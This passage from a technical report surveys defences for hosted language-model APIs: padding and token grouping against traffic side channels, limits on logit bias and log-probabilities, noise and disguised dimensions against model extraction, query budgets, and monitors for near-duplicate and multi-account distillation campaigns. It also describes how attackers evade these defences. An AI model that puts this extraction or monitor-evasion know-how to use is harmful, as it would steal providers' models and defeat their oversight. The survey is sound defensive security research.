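| Injected fake packets | Blurred sizes and timing | 2 to 3 times the traffic | 98.1%, 93.3% |
| Constant-rate delivery | Approximate duration, and sizes unless the server pads them | Bandwidth, delay or both | Not tested |

*Random padding* adds a random number of characters, say between 0 and 31, to each message. An eavesdropper then learns little about a token from a single message, but the randomness partly averages out over a whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, the total padding has a standard deviation of about 92 characters, so an eavesdropper can usually tell a 400-character reply from a 600-character one.

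Padding also does nothing about timing. In Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, the total leak is the sum of three amounts of information:

- what packet sizes reveal
- what packet directions add once the sizes are known
- what timing adds once both are known

Perfect padding would reduce the information from sizes to zero, but it could increase the amount that timing adds, because timing may reveal some of the same things that sizes did. On Microsoft's hosted copy of GPT-4o mini, McDonald and Bar Or still scored 81.8% using timing alone.

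They tested padding on that same copy and judged that it probably removed the practical risk from current attacks. Their evidence is weak. The padded traffic scored 92.9%, but the same model had scored 93.4% without padding in their main experiment. The difference between the two rounds of data collection was therefore about as large as the effect of padding. They also don't report how padding changed the number of false alarms, which matters most when the topic is rare.

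*Grouping tokens* hides their individual lengths. With groups of five, the eight lengths of the sentence about the rash become two, 25 and 11. If a model generates 50 tokens a second, the first token in each group waits 80 ms for the others. McDonald and Bar Or simulated grouping on recorded traffic and found that groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models they tested, though not for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent groups of that size, and the attack still scored 91% and 84% on them.

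A provider could go further and send the whole reply at once, but an eavesdropper would still see its total length. In Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark, a classifier that used only the volume of the reply recognised the prompt's category 37% of the time, compared with 67% for one that used all the reply's features. Customers would also have to wait until the reply was complete before they could start reading it.

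*Injected packets* avoid that delay, because the server sends real tokens immediately and mixes fake messages among them. In simulations, the score based on packet sizes fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but didn't fall for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

With *constant-rate delivery*, the server sends one message at fixed intervals, using an empty one if no token is ready. In Carlini and Nasr's calculations, sending a message every 10 ms caused almost no delay but increased bandwidth by 50 to 300%. Sending one every 80 ms kept the extra bandwidth below 10% but delayed each token by 4 to 13 ms. The delay and extra bandwidth depend on the model's speed. If a newer model generated 100 tokens a second, sending one every 80 ms would stretch a 500-token reply from 5 seconds to 40.

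Constant timing hides the lengths only if all messages, including empty ones, are the same size. The eavesdropper can still see roughly when the reply ends, unless the server keeps sending empty messages afterwards. According to Liu and colleagues, a similar defence for web browsing, BuFLO, more than doubles bandwidth use.

### Which providers have added defences

Cloudflare, which hosts models for other companies, added random padding in response to Weiss and colleagues' attack. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, notified providers of their own attack in June 2025. By their account, OpenAI and xAI addressed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in groups, probably to reduce the number of messages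 rather than protect privacy.

These measures protect only the connection to which the provider applies them. *NetEcho* (2025) describes applications that receive padded or grouped replies from a provider and then stream them to their own users one token at a time. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi network can then record the length of each token.

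## What can providers restrict, and at what cost?

To limit what a paying user can learn from a model's replies, a provider can return less, alter the numbers it returns, or limit and monitor queries. All of these also affect ordinary customers and the researchers who check models from outside. Padding only protects replies from eavesdroppers, and separate caches only protect customers from one another.

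### Returning less

Removing logit bias blocks every known method of rebuilding a full distribution. But Carlini and colleagues note that developers use logit bias to keep a model's output within a fixed format and to imitate fine-tuning by shifting the model's choice of tokens.

They suggest a *block-list* as a replacement, which would let customers ban tokens but not raise or lower their logits by a chosen amount. Customers could still block unwanted words, for example, but the safety of a block-list depends on how the probabilities are calculated and how many tokens can be banned. Suppose the toy spam filter returns its top two log-probabilities and a customer bans "Yes". If the filter calculates the probabilities after the ban, it returns −0.17 for "No" and −2.17 for "Maybe", so the customer learns that the logit of "Maybe" is 2 below that of "No". Banning more tokens would reveal the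 rest. A limit of 300 bans would stop this well before an attacker had the 4,096 or more logits per prompt needed to find a typical hidden dimension.

A provider could also keep both logit bias and log-probabilities but forbid customers from using them in the same query. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes their attack about ten times as expensive. Finding the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 would then have cost roughly $8,000 instead of $800, and a competitor could still easily afford that. Researchers would lose a way to measure the probability of an answer outside the top 20, because they could no longer use logit bias to raise it into the top 20 and read its log-probability.

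Removing log-probabilities makes models harder to audit. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output, average each token's log-probability over repeated queries, and test whether the averages have changed since an earlier date. This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. Chauvin's later method, based on near-ties, needs only text but doesn't work on every endpoint.

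Rounding the scores is a milder restriction, but only severe rounding would conceal the hidden dimension. Rounding to one decimal place creates errors with a standard deviation of about 0.03. In a test described below, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 left the dimension clearly visible, and noise of 0.25 left a trace of it. Rounding to whole numbers creates errors of about 0.29, so it might be barely enough. But a returned log-probability of −1 could then mean any probability from 22% to 61%, which is too vague for most purposes. Rounding the model's weights instead of its scores doesn't help. Carlini and colleagues stored LLaMA 7B's weights at 8 and 4 bits instead of 16 and recovered the same dimension with the same number of queries.

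### Adding noise

Suppose the true gap between two logits is 1, and the server adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every reply. An attacker who repeats the query n times and averages the results reduces the noise to

0.1/√n

After 100 repeats, it is down to 0.01.

In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096. They assumed an attacker who sees every logit for 10,000 prompts. When each reply had fresh noise, the attacker could identify the hidden dimension after averaging about 40 replies per prompt.

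The server can prevent this by calculating the noise from the input, so that repeating a query always returns the same numbers. The noise must depend on the whole input. If it were the same for every prompt, an attacker could remove it by subtracting one reply from another. The same attack would work if the noise depended only on the last few tokens, because the attacker could end every prompt the same way. Boyle and colleagues therefore calculate the noise from the hidden vector and a secret key, so that even a slight change to the vector produces unrelated noise.

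An attacker can still vary the prompt slightly. If 100 versions of a prompt differ only in an unimportant detail, their true logits may be almost the same while their noise is completely different. Averaging the replies then reduces the noise to about a tenth, as before. The small differences between the true logits don't interfere with finding the hidden dimension, because their average still lies in the model's subspace.

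Boyle and colleagues report that their noise withstood averaging over 50 sets of replies, but each set came from different, randomly chosen prompts. Averaging over unrelated prompts also evens out the differences between their hidden vectors, so the information about the dimension shrinks along with the noise. The researchers suspect something similar and leave finding a breaking point to future work. Their test doesn't show how the defence would perform against close variants of one prompt.

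The table shows what some of their settings cost. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Change to the logits | Hid the dimension in their tests | MMLU score | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 57.8% | 0 |
| Add 1 to a quarter of tokens | Yes | 54.6% | 0.18 |
| Add 3 to a tenth of tokens | Yes | 44.8% | 0.47 |
| Add random noise to a quarter of tokens | Yes | 55.3% | 0.14 |
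| Apply softplus, then add random noise to a quarter of tokens | Yes | 56.6% | 0.50 |

*Softplus* is the function log(1 + eˣ), which pushes negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. It preserves the order of the tokens and makes the leading ones less likely to change places when the server adds noise. Boyle and colleagues recommend this method, which lowers the MMLU score by only 1.2 points.

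But MMLU mainly tests whether the right answer still has the highest score. The researchers also checked the quality of generated text, but at a temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its top token. A distance of 0.50 means the altered model gives some group of tokens 50 percentage points more probability than the original. Customers who sample at a temperature of 1 could get noticeably different text, and any log-probabilities they receive would be badly wrong.

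Boyle and colleagues also tried sorting the random noise to match the order of the logits, so that adding it wouldn't change the ranking. The sorted noise alone revealed the hidden dimension. This fits the later finding that token rankings leak an approximate version of the final matrix.

### Disguising the hidden dimension

Carlini and colleagues propose making a model look wider than it is. The provider adds columns to the final matrix W, at right angles to the existing ones, and appends random numbers to the hidden vector before each multiplication.

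In the three-token model, where the logit of "Maybe" is always the sum of the other two, the direction (1, 1, −1) is at right angles to the plane of possible replies. If the server adds 0.01 times this direction to the logits 2, 1 and 3, it returns 2.01, 1.01 and 2.99. This reply is outside the plane, so an attacker who collects several such replies counts three dimensions instead of two. The added amounts must be small enough not to affect the model's answers and large enough for the extra dimension to look real.

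The researchers made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768, which enlarges the final matrix by a third. If the server draws new random numbers for every query, an attacker can repeat a query and average the replies, which shrinks the false dimensions but not the real ones. The server would therefore have to derive the numbers from the prompt. The method also hides only the model's size, so an attacker still learns a subspace that contains the real subspace. Honest auditors get the wrong dimension too.

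A more thorough solution is to change the architecture so that the logits no longer lie in a small subspace. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the last layer in two with a nonlinear step between the parts, but the second part would be very large. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs without this limitation, including models that read and write single bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, fewer than the entries in a typical hidden vector. This is the most expensive of the options they consider because a provider would have to train a new model.

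### A budget of bits

A rate limit caps the number of queries, N. If one reply can reveal at most I bits about a secret, the limit is also a budget of N × I bits. Suppose a system prompt contains a random 128-bit key, each reply reveals at most 0.05 bits about it, and the provider wants to keep an attacker's chance of learning the key below 10%. Fano's inequality gives

chance of success ≤ (N × I + 1) / 128

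so the budget is 11.8 bits, or 236 queries. This is a cautious limit. An attacker with 11.8 bits of information would usually still have an enormous number of possible keys to try, but the formula has to allow for a model that rarely reveals anything and then reveals the whole key at once.

If returning token scores multiplied the leak by ten, roughly in line with Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, the provider would have to lower the limit to 23 queries to keep the same protection. Replacing the key would reset the query budget.

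The value of I is hard to know. Kaneko and Baldwin's estimation methods tend to underestimate it, so a budget based on them would allow too many queries. One unusual query may also reveal far more than an average one. The budget has to cover all of an attacker's queries, but a rate limit usually applies to a single account, so an attacker with 236 accounts could use up the whole budget by sending one query from each.

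Carlini and colleagues considered blocking their own attack by limiting the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. If each query reveals five logits, a limit of 1,638 queries stops an attacker from collecting the 8,192 logits needed to recognise a hidden dimension of that size. The provider can't base the limit on the model's actual dimension, because anyone who found the limit could then work out the dimension. It would also have to track prompts across all its customers, since an attacker could divide the queries among accounts.

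### Spotting near-duplicate queries

An attacker who searches for a decision boundary sends thousands of nearly identical inputs. A *stateful defence* records past queries to look for such inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the defence as reducing each new input to features and comparing them with the stored ones. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the defence rejects the query or bans the account. Researchers have proposed the same approach against model stealing, because some stealing methods create each new query by slightly changing an earlier one.

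Blacklight, one of these defences, rounds an image's pixel values, computes hashes of many segments and stores 50 of them, so two slightly different images still share many hashes. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that standard attacks never succeeded against it. The researchers then adapted six attacks to avoid detection and tested them on four defences, including Blacklight. The success rate of the best attacks rose from almost 0% to almost 100%.

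These defences are vulnerable because the attacker learns from each rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. The defence becomes an oracle for its own rules, much as padding errors turned a server into an oracle in Vaudenay's attack. Feng and colleagues tried several modified defences, but their attacks still had high success rates.

Checking queries for similarity also flags harmless users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which differ little from one moment to the next. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against adaptive attacks to comparing queries one pair at a time. A business that uses the same template for every request to a language model could easily cause false alarms too.

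The provider must also decide whose queries to compare. If it compares only queries from the same account, an attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. Blacklight therefore compares each query with those from all accounts. Its developers estimated that if it cleared its records once a day, an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

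Carlini and colleagues warn that such a shared record creates serious privacy risks. The provider has to keep data about every customer's queries, and a rejection can reveal that someone else recently sent a similar query. A hit in a shared prefix cache leaks the same kind of information. Storing hashes instead of the queries doesn't prevent rejections from revealing this, because the customer sees the rejection either way.

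### One campaign, many accounts

A company that wants to copy a model's abilities can send varied questions rather than near-duplicates and spread them across many accounts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it with a new one.

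One response is to examine all recent traffic together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert 1,500 incoming queries into embeddings and compare them with a sample of past harmless queries. Their measure is

(average similarity within the new queries) + (average similarity within the old ones) − 2 × (average similarity between new and old)

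The measured difference between new and old queries is close to zero if both sets come from the same kind of traffic. It grows if the new queries resemble one another more than they resemble the old ones. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing harmless samples with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

The detector caught every set that consisted entirely of attack queries and raised false alarms on only 0.3% of harmless sets. It caught 93.7% of sets in which 10% of the queries came from the attacker, and 59.0% of sets in which 5% did. PRADA, an older detector adapted to the same test, caught 18.9% of the sets with 5% attack queries and had more false alarms. But Liu and colleagues drew the harmless queries for calibration and testing from the same datasets, so the test didn't include week-to-week changes in what people ask.

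Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on real chat traffic from successive weeks and found a false-alarm rate of 11.6%. Khilar then developed a monitor that looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift in the same direction compared with the previous four weeks. Ordinary users' topics can also shift together, for example when hundreds of students ask the model about the same homework problem before a deadline. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if a group stands out more than the most distinctive groups in past weeks.

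Khilar inserted 50 cooperating accounts into the traffic, each no more active than a typical user, and set aside 17 weeks of data until the monitor's design was final. In those weeks, when campaigns used standard training questions, the monitor caught them 86 to 100% of the time, with about 2% false alarms. When the accounts also sent ordinary questions as cover, the best version caught them in 50 to 96% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that examined each account separately had caught almost none.

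The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on so few weeks. Khilar notes that even 24 weeks without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of 12%. The cooperating accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each test, but 50 accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5% or less. A campaign that grew slowly was also harder to detect, because its own traffic became part of the "normal" weeks used for comparison.

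Evading the monitor did cost the attacker something. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 replies from each type of campaign and tested it on school-level maths problems. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did. Khilar also calculated how many useful questions an attacker can hide among ordinary ones. If a share p of normal queries is useful to the attacker anyway, then out of n queries the attacker can add only about

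√(2 × p × (1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

more before a detector with a false-alarm rate of α could notice, assuming it knows which accounts to watch. In Khilar's data p was 1.48%. Over twelve weeks with 1,640 queries each, the attacker would get about 291 useful queries by behaving normally and could add about 51. Sending four times as many queries would only double that addition.

This limit doesn't help if the attacker forwards genuine requests from real users, as a proxy service can, and saves the replies. Those requests may look exactly like normal traffic. Khilar proves that when they do, a monitor that sees only queries can't catch the campaign without also flagging real users.

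In Khilar's simulations, harmless groups running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts triggered an alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. A provider that banned accounts automatically would therefore shut out many independent evaluators. Monitoring can also help a dishonest provider evade an audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a company selling access to an open model could recognise an auditor's unusual queries and send only those to the genuine model.

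Query monitoring works better when combined with other evidence. When Khilar's method already knew 30% of the cooperating accounts, it found 96 to 100% of the whole group, though the test used idealised thresholds and assumed the group's size was known. Payment details or network addresses could identify those first accounts. Anthropic reports that it looks for coordinated activity across accounts and shares technical indicators with other companies. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so honest applicants in those groups also face more checks.

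### Measures compared

The table lists a reasonable first measure for each leak, including the repairs from earlier sections that apply to only one channel.

| Leak | First measure | Cost | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities and the last layer | Remove logit bias, or stop it from affecting log-probabilities | Less control over output, fewer ways to audit | Bisection, if customers can still set a bias and force the top-scoring token |
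| Decision boundaries and other graded information | Limit queries and look for near-duplicates | False alarms, stored data about queries | Adaptive attacks, many accounts, transfer from similar models |
| Scores from a fine-tuning service | Restrict the training settings | Less control over training | Information in the loss that the service still reports |
| Hidden prompts | Keep passwords and personal data out of them | Developers must store these elsewhere | The gist, and sometimes the wording |
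| Reasoning traces | Bind encrypted records to an account and conversation | Problems when customers switch models or shorten a history | Traces that the model repeats or that an attacker rebuilds from answers |
| Capabilities | Link accounts and look for coordinated queries | Identity checks, false alarms for evaluators | Relayed requests, small campaigns, any answer detailed enough to learn from |
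| Other customers' prompts | Separate caches | Repeated computation, slower replies under load | Users who share one account through a reseller |
| Topics and text of encrypted replies | Pad messages and group tokens | More bandwidth, short delays | Timing, total length, and connections that the provider doesn't control |
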